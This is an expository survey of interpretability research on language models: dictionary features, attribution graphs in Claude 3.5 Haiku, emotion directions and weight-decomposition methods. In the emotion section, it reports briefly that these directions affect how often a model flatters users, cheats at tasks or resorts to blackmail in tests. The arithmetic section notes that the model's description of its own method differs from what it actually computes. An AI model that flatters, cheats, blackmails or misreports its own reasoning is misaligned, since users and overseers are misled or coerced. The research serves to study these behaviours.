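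A forum critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects to the name of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Researchers label features by their strongest activations, but most of the time that this feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. This is a fair warning to anyone who plans to use a feature to detect when a text involves a concept. It matters less for the claim that the model has a concept of the bridge, because the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most.

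When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model identified itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz quote its answer to a question about its physical form: "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* announced that the public could briefly try a version whose answers kept returning to the bridge.

A feature for errors in computer code gives better evidence of understanding than this famous demonstration. It activated when the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt" in programs in three programming languages, but not when the same misspelling occurred in an English sentence. It also activated on division by zero and on attempts to add a number to a piece of text. When the researchers amplified the feature on a correct program, the model predicted an error message. When they set it to a large negative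 value on a program that contained the misspelling, the model predicted the output the corrected program would have printed.

Another feature activates on the names of functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. Amplifying it while the model processed a program that multiplied 1 by 2 made the model output 3 and describe the function as returning a sum. These cases share no particular word, so the feature seems to represent what the code does.

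### How many features are there?

The three autoencoders read the same activations but divided them up differently.

| Features in the dictionary | Never active in 10 million tokens | Remaining features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Concepts that occurred more often in the training text were more likely to have features. They estimated that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would require around a billion working features. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set, and that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take more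 computing power than it took to train Sonnet.

The splitting of San Francisco into eleven features also makes it unclear which dictionary, if any, contains the model's own units. The features in a dictionary depend partly on the penalty used in training. Suppose a mention of London activates two features of strength 1 at right angles, one for cities and one for London. The penalty is $2\lambda$. A single feature that points along their sum can rebuild the same vector at a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours a London feature that includes being a city, and the general city feature then does not activate for London. Researchers call this absorption. Someone who examined only the city feature would see no obvious reason why it fails to activate for London.

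Barez and colleagues list splitting and absorption among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, and add that the features can change when training starts from different random numbers. A feature in a dictionary is therefore good evidence that the model distinguishes something, but not that it uses exactly that unit.

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and automatic tests rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random network still receives a different vector for each word, so an autoencoder can find features for particular words. A feature that responds only to "bridge" is easy to label. A sensible label, or a high average score for such labels, is therefore no evidence that training has built a concept. This result does not explain away the code features, because they respond to many different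 words and changing them changes the model's answers in the expected way, whereas a random network has no sensible answers to change.

### From features to attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model but not how the model computed them. To study that computation, researchers use transcoders. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to approximate an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so researchers can use its features in place of the layer's neurons.

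Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version in which each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W^{\ell'\to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the strengths of the features that read from layer $\ell'$. This shortens the explanation considerably, because a model often repeats and strengthens the same information over several layers, and one cross-layer feature can replace the whole series.

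They trained such transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When the features replaced every MLP in the research model, its most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test passages. (The test left out passages where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the other half are not typical.)

The substitute matches the original model's output half the time, so it is not much use for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore make two corrections for each prompt. They add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original MLP's output, and they fix the attention weights at the values the original model computed. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

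With attention fixed, every influence of one feature on another is a simple product. If feature $s$ has strength $a_s$, and a combined weight $w_{s\to t}$ connects it to feature $t$, its contribution to $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

and adding up all the contributions gives the input of $t$ before its threshold. Suppose that a feature promoting the word "Austin" receives 3 from features for Texas and 2 from features for naming a capital. Its input is 5. If the Texas features were half as strong, it would be 3.5.

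An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of contributions, so a program removes the least important ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of what the graph explains. A researcher then groups related features by hand and labels the groups.

But the graph describes the substitute, which may work differently from the original model. The researchers therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the same features in the original model.

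### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its simplest case was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first have worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

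The graph contained the intermediate step, Texas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then activated features that promote "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing one group at a time. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capital of another state. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt was still about Dallas.

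The last test is especially convincing because changing the intermediate step produced a different, correct answer, which a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" could not have produced. But the graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both a shortcut and the two-step route. Replacing Texas with something other than an American state sometimes worked too, but needed a stronger intervention.

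Other researchers have since reported very similar circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights are public (*ADAG*, 2026). Anyone can now make attribution graphs for another public model, Gemma-2-2B, using the dictionary of about 2.5 million features that *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes.

The 18-layer model used the same mixture of routes to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Features for Jordan promoted basketball, while those for "plays" and "sport" promoted sports in general. Suppressing either group changed the answer substantially but affected the other group less. This is the kind of link that Beckmann and Queloz look for in their second tier of understanding.

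Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku a medical case. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain under her right ribs, a mild headache and nausea, and the model had to choose one other symptom to check for. It chose visual disturbances. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, uses this case to distinguish two routes to an answer. A superficial route goes straight from the listed symptoms to another that often accompanies them, while the other route goes through a diagnosis. The graph showed the second route, through features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's first choice became decreased appetite, which fits its alternative diagnosis of a problem with the bile system.

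### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected it to start the second line without a plan and look for a rhyme only at the end, as a model that writes one token at a time could do.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They also influenced the words leading up to the last one by promoting comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they replaced the planned word with "green", a word from another poem, the line ended in "green". The researchers could change the final word this way only by intervening at the line break.

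They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. For instance, after a first line about moonlight, it wrote about the path of "a lone white rabbit".

This shows that a model trained to predict the next token can compute more than one token ahead. A good rhyme depends on what comes before it, so preparing for the rhyme early makes the whole line easier to predict. However, the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may improvise the others, or the transcoder may lack the relevant features.

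### The same concept in several languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese to find out whether it uses the same concepts in different languages. They found that each computation had three parts that they could change separately: the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applied to, and the language of the answer.

- They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, which they had taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used.
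- They replaced features for small size with features for heat, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the features that identify the language, and the model gave the same answer in the new language.

The features for the first two interventions came only from English prompts, so the interventions' success in French and Chinese is good evidence of concepts shared across languages. However, the synonym features began to work only at about four times their normal strength and had to be raised to six times. Of 27 features in the shared parts of the graphs, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to remain in all three graphs.

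A broader test compared paragraphs with their translations. The shared features were concentrated in the middle layers, while features in the first and last layers depended heavily on the language. Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between English and Chinese. However, the shared features were more strongly connected to English words than to their equivalents in other languages.

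### Adding 36 and 59

People usually add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying 1. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku uses several routes at once. The two most important ones are these:

1. One route handles the last digits. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates features for sums that end in 5.
2. Another route estimates the size. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate features for sums near 92.

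The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. A rough estimate is good enough if it is less than 5 away from the right answer.

The feature for 6 and 9 is an entry in a memorised table, and there is a mathematical reason why the model needs such a step. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers separately has an input of the form $g(a)+h(b)$. Suppose that it should respond to every pair that adds up to 5. For any such feature,

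$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)]$$

If both terms on the left are above zero, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A single step therefore cannot produce a feature for the sum, just as a linear probe cannot compute XOR.

Suppressing the last-digit features disrupted that route but left the estimate mostly intact, and suppressing the rough-size features did the reverse. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. They warn against reading too much into this, since suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning.

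When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is a correct method, but they found no sign of it in the graph for the same conversation, so the description is not evidence of how the model adds. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

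### Is this a principle or a patchwork?

Two other studies analysed addition in language models. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked at individual neurons and found a "bag of heuristics", simple rules that each make certain answers more likely, such as sums in a certain range or sums with a certain last digit. Ameisen and colleagues found much the same in the features they studied, almost none of which represented the complete answer until the last layers.

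Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark began with how models represent the numbers themselves. They found that a model stores a number $a$ partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles:

$$\left(a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right)\qquad\text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10 \text{ and } 100$$

With one circle, the numbers lie along a helix. On the circle for $T=10$, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5, the last digit of the sum. This resembles the clock algorithm that researchers proposed for small networks trained on modular addition.

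The two accounts conflict less than their names suggest. In both, the model works out the approximate size of the sum and some remainders separately, then combines them. Ameisen and colleagues write that the features they found look like high- and low-precision versions of the circular method. However, some features, such as those for numbers that begin with 9, don't fit that description.

"Bag of heuristics" makes the method sound more haphazard than it is, since an estimate and a last digit together determine the sum. The model also uses the method when the text contains no arithmetic problem. For example, the feature for 6 and 9 was active when Haiku predicted the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number was 36, and volume 1 would have appeared in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction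 became 1998.

However, the graphs contain no general procedure, such as carrying, that would work for numbers of any length. The model seems to have learned a real rule for small sums but to apply it through many special cases, rather like the Othello network with its local rules about particular squares.

Some of those special cases may come from the method of analysis. A sparse dictionary represents everything as a list of separate features, even if the model stores it as a smooth curve. A study of a simpler task shows how much difference this can make.

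### Keeping track of the length of a line

Many documents in a model's training text have lines of limited width, so a model has to predict where each line ends. It receives the text only as tokens, which vary in length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Haiku does this. In one example, the limit is 50 characters, and the current line, which ends with "also called", has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring the line to 46, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model would have to start a new line.

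The attribution graph showed the model estimating the length of the current line and the usual line width, comparing the two, and checking whether the word it was about to write would fit in the remaining space. Ten features represented the current length. Each covered a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and about two were active at a time.

Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the activations for each length from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and the ten features were points along it. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the averages. A straight line would put neighbouring lengths too close together to tell apart, while a separate dimension for each length would use more dimensions than necessary.

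To test the curve, they removed its six dimensions, which greatly increased the loss where a new line was due but had little effect on other tokens. They also replaced the average for the current length with the average for another, and the model started new lines as if the line had the other length.

The curve also made the comparison with the width easier to understand. The model stores the width on a similar curve, and some attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other when a certain number of characters remain. Describing the same comparison as a list of features would involve many separate interactions. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra detail a "complexity tax".

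The features were still useful for finding the curve. The researchers had first tried probes and activation swaps without looking at a graph, and made little progress because they were probing for quantities that the model didn't represent cleanly. Once they had the right variable, they could describe it more simply than the dictionary did. The same may be possible for addition, but length is a single known quantity, and for most of what a model represents, nobody knows what curve to look for.

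### What the graphs leave out

The error terms are the most obvious gap. In Haiku, the largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 22%. An error term makes the graph's output correct, but it has no label or inputs, so nobody can trace its influence further back. In one example from the 18-layer model, only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced to the prompt through features alone.

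Because the method fixes the attention weights, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. In one of the main cases, the features for opposites turned "small" into "large" mainly by changing which tokens the attention heads attended to, which the graphs can't show.

The substitute can also respond differently from the model. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature in both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each layer. Some differences come from the substitute's design. For example, on a prompt about capitals, a transcoder without cross-layer features showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other in turn, but the cross-layer version doesn't show this exchange even if it happens in the model. The interventions on the model's actual answers are therefore the most reliable part of the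 evidence, while the long chains of steps between them are less certain.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. These cases prove that particular mechanisms exist, which is enough to refute the view that language models only match surface patterns, but they can't show how common such mechanisms are. On the other prompts, the model's computations may be just as orderly but require better tools to understand, or they may have no short explanation.

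### Looking for concepts that researchers already know

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers using features from sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than an ordinary linear probe on the activations. The probe did very well, including on kinds of requests that were not among its training examples. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

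This result counts against the stronger claims for the method, because one might expect a dictionary of the model's real concepts to help with such a task. Templeton and colleagues had found the opposite in a few cases, where directions they computed from a handful of examples were harder to interpret than features and usually less effective for steering. But DeepMind's researchers had plenty of labelled examples and knew what they were looking for. A dictionary is more useful when nobody has thought of the concept yet, as with the planned rhymes.

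*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) used the simpler approach for concepts that are easy to name. The researchers chose 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. They averaged the activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions, which gave one direction per emotion.

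To test whether these directions tracked more than emotional words, the researchers used prompts that differed only in one number. In one prompt, a user says they took a certain amount of Tylenol for back pain. Activity along the emotion directions changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous.

To test whether the directions affect what the model does, they asked it to choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. The model tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" direction (a correlation of 0.71) and to avoid those that activated "hostile" (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, which on the usual Elo scale would turn an even choice into a 77% preference. Adding "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points.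 Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a direction closely followed its correlation with the model's preferences.

Sofroniew and colleagues report that such directions also influence how often the model flatters users, cheats at tasks or resorts to blackmail in tests. They use the term "functional emotions" and stress that it doesn't imply the model feels anything. They found no lasting emotional state. The directions reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, which may be another character's.

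The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* says that similar activity for "sad" and "dreary" would not be very interesting, since the words often occur together, but that the activity's influence on the model's behaviour is considerably more substantial. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) is more sceptical, noting that human emotions do not have uniform signatures in the brain, whereas the model's signatures are consistent and distinct. It also finds that the directions alter the model's output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation in the way that emotions do in animals.

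The objection is about whether these states should be called emotions. It does little to weaken the evidence for conceptual understanding, because a model can use a concept of fear to predict what frightened people do without being afraid. However, Sonnet 4.5 had been through extensive post-training, so the experiments can't show how much of the link between these concepts and the model's own choices came from learning to predict text.

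## Can a language model's weights be split into parts that make sense?

The attribution graphs and emotion directions that researchers found in Claude describe activations. They don't show which weights write the information in those activations, which weights read it, or what happens in between. Transcoders don't show this either, because they replace an MLP layer with a wider network of a different form, whose features are hard to relate to the original layer's weights. Braun and colleagues point out that without this knowledge, it is hard to change a model's behaviour precisely by editing its weights, or to predict how the model will treat text unlike the text on which researchers studied it.

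Their alternative, parameter decomposition, keeps the model's architecture and rewrites its weights as a sum of simple parts. They hope that each part does one small job and that any prediction needs only a few of them.

### From whole networks to single matrices

The approach dates from January 2025. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact might belong to many neurons in several layers, but together they make up one direction in the space of all the network's parameters. Changing the weights along that direction should change the output when the network uses the fact, and deleting the direction should have no effect on any other input.

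A network's parameters form one long list of numbers, and the 2025 method split this list into several lists of the same length that add up to it. It used gradients to estimate how much each list contributed to the output on a given input, switched off all but the few that contributed most, and trained those few to reproduce the output. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one in which single functions spanned more than one layer. But each part took up as much memory as the whole network, so the method could not be used on anything the size of a language model.

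*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced the gradient estimates with a more direct criterion, which counts a part as unimportant on an input if removing it, wholly or partly, doesn't change the output. It also confined each part to a single matrix. It estimated a part's importance from one token position at a time, so a part would have to get the same rating at two occurrences of "bank" in one sentence. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) added attention to the network that estimates importance, so the estimates can depend on the surrounding words.

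In April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied the approach to a complete language model, the four-layer model that predicts "her" after "The princess lost". They call their version adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

### Splitting a small matrix

Each part in VPD is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of matrix that does anything. It measures how far its input points along one direction, the read direction, and outputs that amount of another direction, the write direction. Here is a two-by-two matrix as a sum of two such parts:

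$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

In each product, the column is the write direction and the row is the read direction. If the input is (1, 1), the part that reads along (1, 1) gets 1 + 1 = 2 and writes 2 × (2, 0) = (4, 0). The part that reads along (1, −1) gets 1 − 1 = 0 and writes nothing. If the input is (1, −1), only the part that reads along (1, −1) writes anything, and the output is (0, 2).

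We could also split this matrix into its two columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This sum is also exact, but the input (1, 1) now uses both parts. One outputs (2, 1), the other outputs (2, −1), and the second numbers cancel. If the model's activations always point along (1, 1) or (1, −1), the earlier split is the better description, because it explains every output with a single part. Which split is better depends on the activations the model produces, not on the matrix itself, so a method for decomposing weights still has to run the model on a lot of text.

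A weight matrix can also be split into a sum of more parts than it has rows or columns. This matters if the model stores features in superposition, since three features that share two dimensions might each need its own part.

In the four-layer model, an attention matrix has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries. A rank-one part of it has a read direction and a write direction of 768 numbers each, or 1,536 in all.

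### What the parts have to satisfy

VPD trains the parts to meet four requirements at once. The most basic is that they add up to the original weights, so training penalises the size of the difference between each weight matrix and the sum of its parts.

The method also requires that few parts matter on any one input. A second network takes the model's activations as input and gives every part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token position. Training penalises the sum of $g^p$, with the exponent $p$ falling from 2 to 0.4 as training proceeds. When $p$ is 2, four parts with an importance of 0.25 add less to the penalty than one part with an importance of 1 (0.25 against 1). When $p$ is 0.4, they add more (2.3 against 1), so the penalty comes to favour a few parts that clearly matter. Anyone who wants to know which parts matter for a new sentence has to rely on the second network's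 importance values. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model has.

Most of the method's novelty lies in the requirement that the output survive the removal of unimportant parts in any combination. The program multiplies each part by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,\qquad 0\le r\le 1$$

A part with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, depending on $r$. The model's predictions should stay the same for every choice of the $r$ values, so training penalizes the divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$ between the original predictions and the new ones. Nobody can check every choice, so training uses some random choices and some adversarial ones, for which a search program adjusts the $r$ values step by step to make the divergence as large as it can.

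A decomposition can leave the model's output unchanged when all the unimportant parts are removed together, yet reveal nothing about how the model works. Braun and colleagues give an example with one part for every passage in the training data. Each part's weights are chosen to reproduce the model's output on its passage, and the part is marked as important only there. This decomposition would pass perfectly, but it would be a lookup table like Block's machine. It fails the stricter test because some of the parts for other passages stay switched on and change the output.

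The last requirement is simplicity. A rank-one matrix is simple, but it can combine two unrelated jobs that are never needed at the same token position. Suppose one part matters at eight positions, four for each job. Splitting it in two leaves the sum of importances at 8, so the penalty described above doesn't favour the split. VPD therefore adds a penalty of $n \log_2(1+n)$ for each part, where $n$ is the number of positions at which the part matters. This comes to 8 × 3.17 = 25.4 for the combined part and 2 × 4 × 2.32 = 18.6 for the two separate ones, so training favours the split.

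### How much of the model do the parts capture?

Braun and colleagues decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the token table. They started with 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 stayed in use. On average, 205 parts mattered at each token position, or 2.1% of those in use.

The number of parts in use seems to depend more on the model than on choices the experimenters made. When they repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many parts available, between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed in use each time, by a somewhat stricter count. Transcoders of different sizes used nearly all their features, because they split broad features into narrower ones. VPD discourages this splitting because the extra fragments would interfere whenever the program left them switched on.

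To check whether the parts make sense, the researchers showed a language model several passages where a part mattered and one where it did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Once they ignored importance values below 0.1, the parts did about as well as ordinary transcoder features.

The parts also helped explain attention, which attribution graphs had taken as given. Several heads in this model's second layer act to some degree as previous-token heads. VPD found one query part and one key part that produce this behaviour in all of them. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had paid much attention to them. Another query part responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and pairs with a key part that responds to "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it seems", but rather crudely, because they also link a verb to an unrelated "it"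 in an earlier sentence.

How well the parts reproduce the model's predictions depends on which of them are switched on.

| Parts switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
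| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

"Pretraining compute recovered" is the share of the original model's training at which it had the same loss as the reconstruction. The model trained for 100,000 steps, so a figure of 11.8% means the reconstruction predicts about as well as the model did after 11,800 steps. Loss falls quickly at first and slowly later, so a small gap in loss can correspond to most of the training. A loss of 2.94 instead of 2.71 means the typical probability of the correct token is about 21% lower. The selected parts therefore fail to reproduce roughly what the model learned in the last 88% of its training, which might include its subtler abilities.

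Few other studies report this measure, and Braun and colleagues could find only one comparison. A sparse autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 10% when it replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4. VPD does about as well while replacing every layer, but in a far smaller model.

### Longer adversarial tests

The decomposition does much worse when the search program has more time to find damaging removals.

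| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that ignored the text and gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the predictions after 160 steps are much worse than blind guessing. The search can weaken only parts that the second network has rated as less than fully important, so some sets of supposedly unimportant parts evidently matter a great deal.

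Even a correct decomposition might fail a long enough search, though. Suppose 100 unused parts each slightly change one token's score, half by 0.1 and half by −0.1. These changes cancel out, but a search that removes the 50 negative parts raises the score by 5, which multiplies the token's odds by about 148. Braun and colleagues limit this by making the search use the same removals for a whole batch of passages, which keeps the removals from fitting the noise in any one passage.

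The researchers admit that they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggest asking which removals someone would realistically make while studying or editing the model. That test is sensible for engineering, but it doesn't settle whether the parts are the model's real mechanisms, because nobody can say how much of the failure at 160 steps comes from noise and how much from mistakes in the decomposition. The researchers suspect that a substantially more robust decomposition is possible.

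### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Hundreds of parts matter somewhere in this sentence, so Braun and colleagues searched for the smallest set that keeps the probability of "her" high at this one position. They then drew an attribution graph of how strongly each part influences the others. When they required only that the selected parts produce "her" with all the others removed, six parts were enough, along two routes:

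1. At "princess", two parts in the first layer's MLP respond to the word and write a vector that also appears for women's names and other text about women. A value part in the last attention layer reads that vector, and an output part writes the result at "lost", where it raises the score of "her".
2. At "lost", two parts in the third layer's MLP respond to the verb and raise the scores of pronouns.

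Removing the first route's output part from the full model makes "his" the most likely next token. The six parts also predict "her" after "The lady lost", which they could not do if they had only memorised "princess".

Six parts are also enough to predict "his" after "The prince lost". Two of them respond to the verb. The other four, on the route from "prince", are less specific to one sex than their counterparts for "princess": they are active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the six parts from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts "his" unless something in the sentence indicates a woman.

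The two routes are real, but the adversarial test shows that this explanation of the prediction is badly incomplete.

| Parts in the graph | Only these parts | Others at random strengths | Others at adversarial strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The figures are probabilities of "her". If the other parts were irrelevant to the prediction, changing their strengths would not affect it, but four steps of search brought the probability almost to zero. When Braun and colleagues used adversarial removals while selecting the graph, they got one with 150 parts. Even with that graph, the probability can still fall from 0.586 to 0.443, so the graph leaves something out.

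The six-part graph already showed a sign of this, since it gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does. Some of the model's other parts promote different continuations, and others suppress those continuations. When all of these parts are switched off, hardly any other word gets much probability. The six parts explain why the model favours "her" over "his", but not why the probability of "her" is 0.586 instead of 0.9, which also depends on how the model handles "everything" and "the".

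A claim that a part is irrelevant is a claim about what happens without it, even if no real sentence would ever switch off such a carefully chosen set of parts. Braun and colleagues think the same problem affects a large fraction of the research that finds circuits by removing everything else and checking that the behaviour remains. If they are right, many published circuits are enough to produce a behaviour but leave out much of what the network uses for it. They don't claim to understand their own larger graph. They followed its two strongest routes and left most of the 150 parts unexplained.

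### Closing a bracket

In mathematical text, an opening `<` usually needs a closing `>` later. After `< u , v`, the model gives `>` a probability of 0.547. The adversarially selected graph for this prediction has 158 parts, most of which seem to specialise in closing delimiters, and some in angle brackets alone.

The two parts that raise the score of `>` most directly are in the MLPs of the third and fourth layers. Removing either one from the full model lowers the probability of `>` to 0.243 or 0.158, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then favours other closing symbols, such as a round bracket, so it apparently still has the information that something is open, but not which symbol opened it.

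Attention carries that information from `<` to `v` through the second and third layers, which work partly in sequence, like the two heads of an induction circuit. The second layer generally attends to recent tokens and punctuation, so it brings some of the information along. That information then helps trigger a more specific query in the third layer, for an opening delimiter.

This case also shows how an ordinary ablation can mislead. Removing the second layer's attention output at `v` from the full model lowers the probability of `>` from 0.547 to 0.015, which shows that the layer is essential. But if the researchers run only the graph's parts and make the same removal, the probability stays at about 1. It falls to 0.021, close to the full model's result, only when they set the remaining parts to adversarial strengths.

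### Editing the weights by hand

If a part's read direction determines when it acts and its write direction determines what it does, changing the write direction should change the effect without changing the occasion. Braun and colleagues tried this on emoticons. They found six parts in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all to a colon elsewhere. They chose one and replaced its write direction with one that raises the score of "o":

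$$W' = W + (u_{\text{new}} - u_{\text{old}})\,v^{\top}$$

The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces, like ":o", without having been trained to do so. This effect was expected from the description of the part.

The researchers also fine-tuned the same matrix with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the weights. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed the rest of the text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The hand edit was the first technique they tried, and they chose the task because the model happened to have parts devoted to emoticons. The edit is good evidence that this part does what they thought, but hand editing is not yet a better tool than training.

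### Influence is not yet computation

The graphs for "her" and `>` show how strongly one part influences another on one prompt. Braun and colleagues calculate this influence from the gradient, which measures how much a small change in one part's activation would change the other's. They acknowledge that the graphs do not explain the computation. A reader could not work out the model's output from a graph without also running the model, because the graph does not include the rule for how several parts together produce the next one.

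Those rules depend on the non-linear steps. Two parts that write to the same neuron can have no effect separately but a large effect together, which a single number for each part's influence cannot capture. Gradients can also mislead. If an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change to the score makes almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero even though removing a part that contributes to the score might matter a lot. A preliminary study by the same group suggests that parts interact at the neurons in simpler ways than they might have, but the researchers call it far from definitive.

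### Larger models

The model in these experiments is tiny by current standards. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried VPD on one matrix from each of three larger models and compared it with their own method, ASPD. In ASPD, each part of the weights shares an on-off switch with one feature of the activations, similar to a sparse autoencoder feature. The parts must also reproduce their own matrix's output, while VPD checks only the model's final predictions.

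| Test | Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd passage identified (chance: 20%) | VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| | ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Precision of an edit (random edit: 1) | VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| | ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

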